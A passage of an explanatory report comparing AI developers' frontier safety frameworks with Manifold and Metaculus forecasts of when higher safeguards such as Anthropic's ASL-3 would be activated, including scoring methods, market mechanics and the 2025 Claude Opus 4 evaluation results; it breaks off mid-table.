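# Crowd forecasts of when AI developers would activate higher safeguards, and what happened in 2025

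## Safeguard levels, crowd forecasts and how to compare them with events

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out in advance which dangerous abilities an AI developer will test its models for and which protections it will add once a model has them. The abilities are usually helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the non-profit that proposed the idea. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and each company tests and judges its own models.

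The frameworks tie a public step, activating higher safeguards, to private test results, so outsiders can try to predict that step. Before and during 2025, people did so on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and in one large survey. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July each applied stronger protections to a new model as a precaution, without finding that the model had crossed the threshold for them. Google DeepMind reported warning signs but went no further. Whether the crowds predicted these events depends a good deal on the exact wording of the forecasting questions, and therefore on the wording of the frameworks.

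### The three frameworks in 2025

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2025 an ASL was a set of safeguards, although people often used the term to grade models, as in "an ASL-3 model". In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May that year, each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by people using the model, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Every model Anthropic had released by then ran under ASL-2, a baseline meant to stop opportunistic attackers.

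ASL-3 has stricter requirements for both deployment and security. The company has to make the model robust against people who persistently try to misuse it, and protect the weights against criminal hackers, terrorist groups and most other attackers, though not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the deployment safeguards as extra language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. For security, Anthropic counted more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure computing environments. Because a model's weights take up so much space, this limit slows down anyone trying to steal them.

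The most relevant trigger here is CBRN-3, a capability threshold named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A footnote in the company's activation report instead uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying", which taken literally is a lower threshold. A separate capability threshold triggered only part of ASL-3. A model able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic would need the ASL-3 security standard, even if it couldn't help with weapons.

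To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic must show that it is far enough below the capability threshold. The company can upgrade the safeguards without showing that the model is dangerous. Staff must map the likely threats, run tests that give strong evidence the model lacks the relevant skills, and try to draw out its best performance, including from versions without safety training. They must also informally forecast how much the results will rise before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. If the company cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

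A footnote to that rule looks, in hindsight, like a forecast of its own. Anthropic warned there of a possibly "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold, yet the company cannot rule the risk out and applies the safeguards anyway. Anthropic (2026), in its running list of revisions, mentions no change to the rule in either of the spring 2025 updates, so forecasters could probably have read it from October 2024 onwards. (The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026; the 2025 text is the one that matters for the 2025 questions.)

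OpenAI's levels describe a model's capabilities, not its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of 15 April 2025, dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. These apply in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them "create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards against misuse sufficiently reduce the risk, and it must also tighten the security around the model.

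The decision starts with automated tests, and for each one OpenAI has set in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, weighs the results together with any other evidence. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work with outside experts. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI commits to less than Anthropic does when the result is uncertain. If a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards before any formal finding, but did not promise to treat the model as if it had crossed. The panel's listed options do not include treating a model as High without a finding, although OpenAI left the list open-ended. The framework that a forecaster could read in the spring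 of 2025 therefore allowed OpenAI to take a precautionary step, but contained no rule that made one likely.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels, or CCLs. According to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), its researchers trace the paths by which a model could cause severe harm and then work out the least a model would have to be capable of to play a part. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), dated 4 February 2025, the level for weapons is "CBRN uplift 1". A model reaches it when it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", enough to raise substantially that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. ("Dual-use" protocols are laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful applications.)

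Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each CCL. A model that reaches this threshold in the company's "early warning evaluations" may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The company then reviews how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The plan can range from halting deployment, if no adequate protection is available, to only running more tests, if the model is still far from the CCL. Google DeepMind can therefore report an alert and truthfully add that none of its models has reached a CCL. A forecasting question about CCLs alone will not count the alert.

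*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, treats CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High as the same threshold. That is roughly fair, since both concern novices and weapons that already exist, but of the two, only OpenAI's has a stated baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so help that a novice could already get from a rival's chatbot still counts towards High. A threshold's wording might also change between the day someone makes a forecast and the day the question closes. By December 2025, for example, METR was quoting a third version of Google DeepMind's framework, in which the weapons level concerned "low to medium resourced actors" and extra expected harm "at severe scale", so a forecast made in February would have been based on older wording.

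### Capability, finding and safeguards

Suppose someone wants to forecast "ASL-3 by the end of the year". At least three different events could count as a yes:

- **The model has the capability.** It really can give a novice significant help with a weapon, whether or not anyone has measured this.
- **The developer says that it has.** The company publishes a finding that the model has crossed the threshold.
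- **The developer applies the safeguards.** The company releases the model under the higher protections.

When developers activate safeguards as a precaution, they turn on the protections before tests have shown that the model is capable enough to require them. On a naive reading of the frameworks, the model would first become capable enough, tests would show it, and the company would then announce the result and turn on the protections, all within a short time.

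1. The developer evaluates a new model and finds it clearly better than the last one at tasks that stand in for weapons work.
2. The results are too high to show that the model is safely below the threshold and too weak to show that it is above. More testing might settle the matter, but, as Anthropic noted, it takes longer to determine a model's status as models approach the thresholds.
3. The developer releases the model anyway, with the higher safeguards in place.
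4. The verdict stays open. If later tests put the model above the threshold, little changes for the public, because the safeguards are already running. If they put it below, the developer may take the safeguards off again.

After the third step, a question about safeguards has resolved yes, but a strict question about a finding has not and may never do so. Nobody outside the company knows whether the model has the capability, and the company has just announced that it doesn't know either. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 and that it might remove the protections later. A forecaster could have correctly predicted Anthropic's actions that month and still have lost mana by misjudging which of the three events the question writer meant.

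The essay on biological risk distinguishes a company's decision to activate safeguards from the capability that prompts it. It puts the median date for AI that supports novices with known biological weapons at late 2025, months after both companies had acted, and treats what the companies said only as evidence about the capability. Plenty of other writing is less careful, and the essay itself blurs the distinction when it describes a model that has reached CBRN-3 as being "at ASL-3", since ASL-3 is a set of safeguards rather than a property of the model.

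A developer can introduce safeguards before its tests come back uncertain. Anthropic said it prepared ASL-3 before it knew it needed it so that the protections would be ready in time and it could start fixing their faults. The date on which safeguards arrive therefore depends on the model and on the company's caution, engineering progress and release plans. A forecaster who knows a lot about biology but little about Anthropic could predict the capability correctly and still be wrong by a year about the safeguards.

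### How Manifold and Metaculus arrive at a number

Anyone can write a question on Manifold and open a market on it. Traders use a play currency called mana to buy YES or NO shares, and each correct share pays one mana when the question resolves. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance therefore expects to gain by buying YES at 0.50. A YES price of 0.75 means a 75% probability. Traders usually trade with an automated market maker, a formula backed by a pool of mana, which raises the price of whichever shares people buy.

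The creator of a Manifold question resolves it using their own judgement, and Manifold intervenes only in exceptional cases. The creator can choose yes, no, a percentage in between, or N/A, which cancels the market and returns the traders' mana. On a question about ASL-3, the creator can therefore decide whether a precautionary activation counts, and traders who know this are partly forecasting that decision.

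The reliability of a market price depends on how many people have bet on it. In a simple version of such a market maker, the pool starts with equal numbers of YES and NO shares, the formula keeps their product constant, and the probability is the NO shares' fraction of the pool. If the pool has 100 of each, the price is 50%. When one person spends 50 mana on YES, the pool gains 50 new shares of each kind, and the bettor receives YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 150 NO and about 67 YES, so the price rises to 69%. With 1,000 of each in the pool, the same bet moves the price only to 52%.

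Real markets start with a small pool that grows as traders join. According to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, the site adds 20 mana to the pool for each of the first 50 traders and 5 for each one after that. A market with only a handful of traders therefore reflects few opinions, and its small pool lets the latest trade outweigh the earlier ones. Someone else can correct an odd price by trading against it, but on an obscure question that can take a while.

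Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its help page gives an example with three forecasters. On the first day, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the prediction falls to 60%. When Bailey withdraws after the third day, it falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. If there were 300 forecasters, one departure would hardly change it.

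Crowd forecasts can be useful because people know different things and err in different directions, so their errors roughly cancel. According to Metaculus, this works only if the group is not "biased in the same way". Errors cancel better among three hundred people than among three, but the larger number doesn't help if they all assume that a company will announce a finding before it acts.

When a Metaculus question asks when something will happen, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates, and the question resolves to the date of the event. Only the site's administrators resolve public questions, and they follow the written criteria and normally ignore the background text. They can void a question as "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, or as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. The criteria might not cover, for example, a release under higher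 safeguards with no finding attached. A Metaculus resolution therefore depends less on one person's reading than a Manifold resolution does, but the question is more likely to end without an answer.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of how far a probability was from the outcome is the Brier score. For N yes-or-no questions, with *p* the forecast probability and *o* equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the average squared gap:

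Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. If a market gives a 30% chance that some developer will apply new safeguards by the end of the year, and one does in October, the market's score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If no developer had done so by the end of the year, the score would have been 0.30² = 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021.

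The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster's real belief is *q*, the score they should expect from announcing *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A simple linear score lacks it, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with a die. If your score is just the probability you gave to what happened, you do better on average by saying a six is 5% likely than by giving the true 17%. Metaculus now ranks its forecasters with a different proper rule, based on logarithms, but the Brier score is easier to read and works equally well for market prices.

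A score on one question is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. The 30% in the example might have been exactly right, and a forecaster who correctly gives 30% will still score 0.49 three times in ten. Metaculus advises against reading much into single questions. More questions help only if they are about different things. Most of the 2025 questions on ASL-3 depended on one decision by one company, so a crowd that misjudged that decision would have done badly on all of them.

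Metaculus had the same problem when it compared AI forecasters with human ones, so it weighted each of N logically related questions as log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1) of a question. Three related questions then count as one and a half. Even with more than a hundred scored questions, its staff found a lot of noise in the rankings. The 2025 safeguard questions provide far fewer independent cases, so their Brier scores can show how a forecast turned out but not how good the forecasters were.

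The date of a forecast also matters, because a probability of 95% on the morning of an announcement shows less foresight than 60% six months before. A Brier score should come with the date of the forecast, and comparisons between crowds should use forecasts made equally far ahead of the event.

### Dating an old price

Both platforms graph past forecasts on the question's own page, and that graph is the best evidence where it is readable. Where it isn't, one has to work from captures, which are copies of the page that web archives and search tools happen to have stored. A capture preserves the price, but its date is the date of storage. Because the stored page may already have been an older copy, the price can be days or months older than that date, though it cannot be newer.

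A Manifold market's page shows how many people have traded and how much mana they have traded in total. Neither figure normally goes down, so both can be used to put captures of the same market in order. If one capture shows 40 traders and a volume of 9,000 mana, and another shows 55 traders and 14,000 mana, the price in the first capture is the earlier one, even if its storage date is later. Working out the actual dates requires something else on the page, such as a dated comment or a reference to a known event. Two captures with the same counts come from the same stretch of trading and should not be treated as independent readings.

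Prices also survive as quotations in other people's writing, but a quoted price may date from after the event and so not be a forecast of it. The footnotes of *AI and Biological Risk* give 37% for Anthropic announcing an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025, and 65% for OpenAI reporting a score of High or above on CBRN. The essay discusses GPT-5, so if its author looked up the prices while writing, both date from after the companies had acted, and neither is evidence that anyone foresaw the activations. But the 37% suggests that, months after Anthropic had activated ASL-3, traders still doubted that its announcement met the question's requirements.

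## Manifold on whether an ASL-3 model would be released by the end of 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, opened two Manifold markets on ASL-3 with almost identical wording. The first, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3* (LLM means "large language model" and EOY means "end of year"), resolved NO. The second, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, resolved YES on 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Five days before the release, the market's price was 81%.

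The traders' forecast looks good, but part of that 81% probably came from Anthropic, which had written in February that its next model might well need ASL-3. Some traders also thought the market should not have resolved YES, because Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

### The question and its creator

Mowshowitz took his definition from the first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023. A system was ASL-3 if it would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". Any developer's model could count if the developer had released it by the deadline to at least a substantial group of outside testers. The market's description lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 as current systems that didn't qualify, so the wording probably dates from late 2023.

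Mowshowitz would decide the rest himself, resolving the market YES "if in my best judgment this happened". He promised to give large weight to Anthropic's statements and general consensus, but reserved the right to disagree with them if he felt strongly enough. He could also resolve to a percentage if there was real uncertainty, though he thought he was very unlikely to do so.

Mowshowitz's own test for autonomy was whether reasonable people would be tempted to give the model real tasks with real stakes because it made economic sense. By the spring of 2025, a trader could have argued that coding agents already passed it. But Mowshowitz had also promised to adopt Anthropic's definition if the company clarified it, and by late 2024 Anthropic was testing for something harder, the ability to do AI research. The outcome ultimately depended on biological risk rather than autonomy.

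The word "dangerously" in the title puzzled at least one trader, who asked whether the model had to be one that Anthropic's own rules would bar from release. The trader was told that the release of any ASL-3 model would count. Another trader asked whether Mowshowitz would wait for Anthropic's judgement on a model released at the very end of the year, and he said he would "if the answer isn't obvious".

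A more serious problem with Mowshowitz's definition arose after he wrote it, when Anthropic changed how it used the term. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic described ASL-3 as the "next level of risk", which made it a class of system. In the version of 15 October 2024, it defined its ASL Standards as "a set of technical and operational measures" for training and deploying models safely. Mowshowitz kept the old definition, so his traders were betting on a property of models while Anthropic, the company whose statements mattered most, used the term for safeguards.

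### Prices and public signals

The table sets the market prices beside what Anthropic's staff had made public. Prices carry the date of their capture.

| Date | Event or price |
|---|---|
| Undated, early | 2024 market at 20% and at 13% |
| 11 November 2024 | Anthropic's chief executive talks of reaching ASL-3 in 2025 |
| 30 November 2024 | 2024 market at 4%, with 74 traders and 9,452 mana traded |
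| 1 January 2025 | 2024 market resolves NO |
| 31 January 2025 | 2025 market at 53%, with 49 traders and 4,727 mana traded |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic writes that its next model may need ASL-3 safeguards |
| 17 May 2025 | 2025 market at 81%, with 53 traders and 7,907 mana traded |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards |
| 23 May 2025 | 2025 market resolves YES, with 60 traders and about 18,000 mana traded |

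The two undated prices come from previews of the 2024 market on other pages. The 13% appears in the description of the 2025 market. That preview still showed 13% after the 2024 market had resolved NO, so it must have been frozen, probably since Mowshowitz wrote the 2025 question. The 20% appears in the same kind of preview on Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies*. The price may have been higher at some point, because one trader, excited by a news report about an early version of GPT-5, placed a YES order with a limit of 35%.

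By the time of Manifold's page of 30 November, traders had all but given up on 2024. The market gained no new traders in December, although some 2,500 more mana changed hands. One commenter thought that OpenAI's o3 might qualify, but OpenAI had not released it. (It did so the following April, and the 2025 market stayed open.)

A commenter on the 2024 market also pasted in a forecast by Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Clinton had written on the discussion site Hacker News that ASL-3 was "somewhat likely within the next 6-9 months", with "maybe 50% odds". The comment is undated but was posted by 30 November 2024. The events of 22 May 2025 fall within Clinton's nine months only if he wrote the forecast after about 22 August 2024. His estimate was a more definite number than anything Anthropic's leadership gave in public.

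Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was vaguer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he called the timing "hotly debated within the company" and said, "I would not be surprised at all if we hit ASL-3 next year." He added that it was still possible in 2024 and that he would be very surprised if it took until 2030. He also said Anthropic was working on the security and deployment measures and expected to be ready "quite soon". According to a Bloomberg report that Willison (2024) quoted on 14 November, the interview came out on a Monday, which makes it 11 November.

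A listener to the interview could reasonably conclude that ASL-3 was close, but had much less reason to expect Anthropic to act without finding that a model was dangerous. Amodei explained the policy as a set of if-then commitments in which "you clamp down hard when you can show the model is dangerous". He added that the company needed a buffer to avoid missing the danger. But he also described ASL-3 as a point that models reach, a month after Anthropic had redefined it as a set of safeguards.

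The 53% in Manifold's capture of 31 January is the closest thing to an advance forecast of the 2025 event. It was recorded before anyone had publicly tied ASL-3 to a particular model, but after Amodei and Clinton had spoken, and taking them at their word would give about even odds. It therefore doesn't show what traders believed before any hint from Anthropic. The early prices on the 2024 market may come closer to that, but they concern a different year.

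That changed on 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the model was far enough below the thresholds to stay at ASL-2, but that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Wu (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, linked to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* on the day of the release, so traders could read it immediately.

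Unlike the interview, the card also contained a hint of how the decision might go. Anthropic's testers and the internal team that reviews their work had needed several rounds of argument to settle on ASL-2 for Claude 3.7, because the results formed "complex patterns". The company expected most frontier models to "soon face similar challenges in capability assessment". A careful reader could have guessed that the next assessment might be uncertain, and the policy already specified what Anthropic would do in that case.

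Mowshowitz's *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025) has a section headed "ASL-3 is Coming Soon, and With That Comes Actual Risk". Because Mowshowitz would be resolving the market, his view was itself evidence of how it might resolve.

The next capture of the Manifold market, from 17 May, shows 81%. Since January, the market had gained only four traders and about 3,200 mana in volume, so the move reflects a few people's trades. The dates of those trades are unknown. The February card is the obvious cause, but the market covered every developer, so news about OpenAI's models could also have contributed.

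The 81% forecast was not necessarily too low, even with such a plain hint. A trader had to multiply the chance that a developer would act in 2025 by the chance that Mowshowitz would count it, and putting each at 90% gives 81%.

Anthropic knew more than the traders did. In its May report, it disclosed that after launching Claude 3.7 it had decided to protect its next most advanced model pre-emptively, "even if we had not yet determined" that this was necessary. From then on, the main uncertainty about the safeguards was the release date, but traders in March and April were still trying to predict a test result that the decision didn't depend on.

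More than half of the trading in the 2025 market took place after the 17 May capture, and much of it probably came after the news, so these late trades don't show whether traders foresaw the outcome. One trader spent 2,750 mana on YES while commenting that the market should resolve that way. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the news also leaked briefly when TIME published its story about the safeguards before the launch and then temporarily took it down.

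### What Anthropic found in May 2025

Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. That day it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models distinguishes tests that can rule a capability out from tests that can rule it in. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that it lacks the capability, but doing well proves much less. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and they are harder to run because they usually involve human participants. Anthropic relied mostly on rule-out tests, which ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 but not ASL-3.

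The main results on biology were as follows.

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a bioweapon | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | Lower than Opus 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | Lower than Opus 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
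| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

The uplift trial was the test closest to the threshold's wording. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. The ratio of the two averages is the uplift, about 2.5.

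That is below 2.8, the level up to which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. The company nevertheless called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. The scores support that judgment. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score and well within the margin. The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's score. Had that group averaged 38%, the uplift would have been about 1.7, and at 12% it would have been above 5. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and someone with a written plan would still have much to do to produce a weapon.

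Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25%, would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4 times, and no model could have reached the level of "significant additional risk". Anthropic didn't publish the range of scores or the grading rubric, so outsiders can't tell whether scores could exceed 100%.

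Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If this meant a simple difference in scores, the assisted group would have to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggested it might instead be the gain divided by the assisted group's score. By that measure, 0.8 is the same threshold as 5×, because four fifths of a fivefold score is gain, and Opus 4 scores about 0.6.

Anthropic's human uplift trial had faults, but few other companies had anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

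The results of the virology tasks, in which the model had to work through many steps of acquiring a pathogen, are harder to reconcile with an undecided verdict. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one of the two. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation, but the company still concluded that the model didn't need ASL-3. In both cases, Anthropic weighed all the results, including some that pointed the other way, rather than applying the thresholds mechanically. On the 33 questions about bioweapons, Opus 4 did no better than its predecessors, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

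Expert testers seem to have strongly influenced Anthropic's decision. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside partners told Anthropic that the model behaved "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested. Forecasters relying on public benchmark scores would not have seen this evidence.

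Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, concluded that the industry's tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility. That seems right, but it also means the activation is only weak evidence that Opus 4 had the capability.

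### The safeguards and the missing verdict

The deployment safeguards target what Anthropic calls universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's protections. A would-be attacker needs help with many steps, so the company focused on blocking long chains of assistance and didn't try to block every isolated fact. Its staff listed forbidden, allowed and borderline uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained filters on them. Anthropic also set up a bounty for finding jailbreaks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions from the safeguards.

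In a broad test of plainly harmful requests, the safeguards raised the share of harmless responses only from 98.43% to 98.76%. But the filters blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran the biology prompts.

An employee who wants access to the model weights now needs a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company computers run only approved software. About 5.2% of staff worked on security, just inside the standard's expected range of 5 to 10%.

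Anthropic promised to keep studying Opus 4, but it does not appear to have published a final conclusion. The system card's list of changes, which runs to September 2025, includes only a footnote, formatting fixes and some corrected coding results. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August, included some further ASL-3 tests as well as tests to rule out ASL-4.

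Opus 4.1 ran under ASL-3, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL-2. As the models improved, it mattered less whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and the company turned its attention to the next level. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a commentary on the rewritten policy, the ASL-3 protections are to continue across Anthropic's models, so the "provisional" step became permanent without any announcement that the threshold had been crossed.

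### Did the safeguards make it an ASL-3 model?

Traders began arguing as soon as the news was out. One bought 50 mana of NO and quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. This trader took the market to be about whether a model had "ASL-3 level capabilities", not whether it was subject to ASL-3 safety measures. Another trader, Eric Neyman, wasn't aware of enough evidence yet for YES, so he asked Mowshowitz to respond.

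The reply to Neyman, which reads as Mowshowitz's own, was that if Anthropic has to deploy the ASL-3 precautions, the model is ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works". The reasoning seems to be that a model that might well help a novice build a weapon is dangerous to release now, whatever later tests show. On this view, a company that can no longer rule out such help has in effect conceded that its model is dangerous.

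The answer depends largely on what "has to" means. Anthropic's policy required the higher safeguards for any model that the company couldn't show to be far enough below the threshold, which supports the reply. But the company also described its step as one that the policy "allows", and had decided on it in principle before it finished testing Opus 4. If Anthropic would have applied the safeguards anyway, their presence is weak evidence about the model.

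The market's definition supported a better argument for YES, although no trader made it in the comments on the page. The definition compares a model with search engines and textbooks, and Anthropic had just run that comparison. People with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Better plans on paper may not amount to a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe, especially when all of them had critical failures. Still, YES was a defensible reading of the evidence, and Mowshowitz had told traders from the start that they were betting on his judgement.

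The objectors' best point was that Mowshowitz resolved the market too early. He had said that he would wait for Anthropic's judgement if the answer wasn't obvious, and Anthropic said it didn't know yet. He resolved it within a day, with seven months left to run, and didn't use the percentage option. But if he had waited, Anthropic would still have made no finding by the end of the year, and he would have faced the same decision. Traders in Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* faced the same facts under much stricter wording, which required an announcement "without hedging".

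## Manifold on an unhedged announcement, the date and the cause of ASL-3

A user called cash opened that market and left less to personal judgement than Mowshowitz had. It would resolve NO unless Anthropic or its leadership publicly asserted by the end of 2025, "clearly, credibly, and without hedging", that one of the company's systems was ASL-3. Another user, Hedgehog, ran several smaller markets on when the first ASL-3 system would appear and whether misuse or autonomy would be the reason. All of these markets relied on Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3, and none specified how it would resolve if the company applied ASL-3 safeguards without saying that its model needed them.

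### An announcement "without hedging"

The dates below are storage dates, not dates of trading.

| Stored | Price of YES | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2024 | 59% | 20 | 781 |
| 10 January 2025 | 65% | | |
| 31 January 2025 | 75% | | |
| April 2025 | 72% | 27 | 1,027 |
| Just after 22 May 2025 | 93% | | |
| July 2025 | 89% | 36 | 1,845 |
| October 2025 | 89% | 36 | 1,845 |

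The trader count in the first row comes from an undated copy with the same price. The rows without a count come from lists of related questions on other markets' pages, such as Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*. An undated copy of Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report*, one of Hedgehog's markets, lists cash's market at 82%. That copy shows fewer traders than the April copy of the same market, so the 82% is probably older than the 72%. The 82% could reflect a brief reaction to Anthropic's warning in February that its next model might need ASL-3.

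The 75% looks odd next to the 53% in Mowshowitz's market, which has the same storage date. Mowshowitz's question was easier to satisfy, because any developer's model could count and no plain announcement was needed. If Anthropic did announce an ASL-3 system in 2025, it would almost certainly release it at the same time, so Mowshowitz's market would resolve YES too. Cash's market should therefore have had the lower price. A trader who bought YES from Mowshowitz at 0.53 and NO from cash at 0.25 would have paid 0.78 mana for a pair of shares almost certain to pay at least 1. But people had traded only about 1,000 mana in cash's market by April, so they had little to gain by correcting its price.

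By the spring the prices made more sense, with cash's market at 72% in April and Mowshowitz's at 81% in mid-May. Dividing 72 by 81 suggests that traders saw almost a 90% chance of Anthropic making an announcement "without hedging" if Mowshowitz's market resolved YES. This figure is approximate, because the two prices are some weeks apart and come from a few dozen people. It still looks too high, even without hindsight, because Anthropic's rule for uncertain cases allowed the company to activate the safeguards without having anything unhedged to announce.

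When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the Manifold user cash planned to resolve the market YES the next morning unless someone objected, quoting the company's statement that it had activated the ASL-3 standards. A trader then pointed out that Anthropic had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. According to the comments, cash hadn't considered this and decided to wait for "a final determination", because the market's description ruled out hedging and this was a significant hedge.

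That was the better reading of the question, but it should have worried anyone holding YES. The final verdict never seems to have come, and under cash's written rules, no announcement by the end of the year meant NO. Yet the market was still at 89% in July. That price made sense only if traders expected Anthropic to make a plainer statement within months or cash to reconsider. More likely, most of them had bought their shares earlier and stopped paying attention. A NO share cost 0.11 mana and would have paid 1, but apparently nobody traded after July, since the October copy shows the same volume and number of traders.

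That copy on Manifold shows the market still open, and its final resolution is unclear. The 37% that *AI and Biological Risk* quotes for an ASL-3 announcement by the end of 2025 matches none of these prices. It may come from another question, or from trading between the known copies. The 37% is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that traders had come to doubt that an announcement would come.

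Anthropic was perhaps never likely to satisfy cash's wording, even with a more dangerous model. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, the company explained that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safety measures, and that calling a model ASL-3 was a colloquial way of saying that its capabilities merited them. Anthropic dropped the colloquial use in October 2024. The company could also apply the protections without declaring a model dangerous. In 2026, it kept the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 5 because, it wrote, "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons.

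### The date of the first ASL-3 model

In Hedgehog's "credible report" market, traders bet on the quarter in which someone would first publish credible evidence that a model was ASL-3. A catch-all answer covered every date outside the listed quarters. The prices in three copies were as follows.

| Quarter | Mid-December 2024, 7 traders | April 2025, 8 traders | After the activation, 12 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
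| 2023 Q4 | 3% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2024 Q1 | 6% | 3% | 1% |
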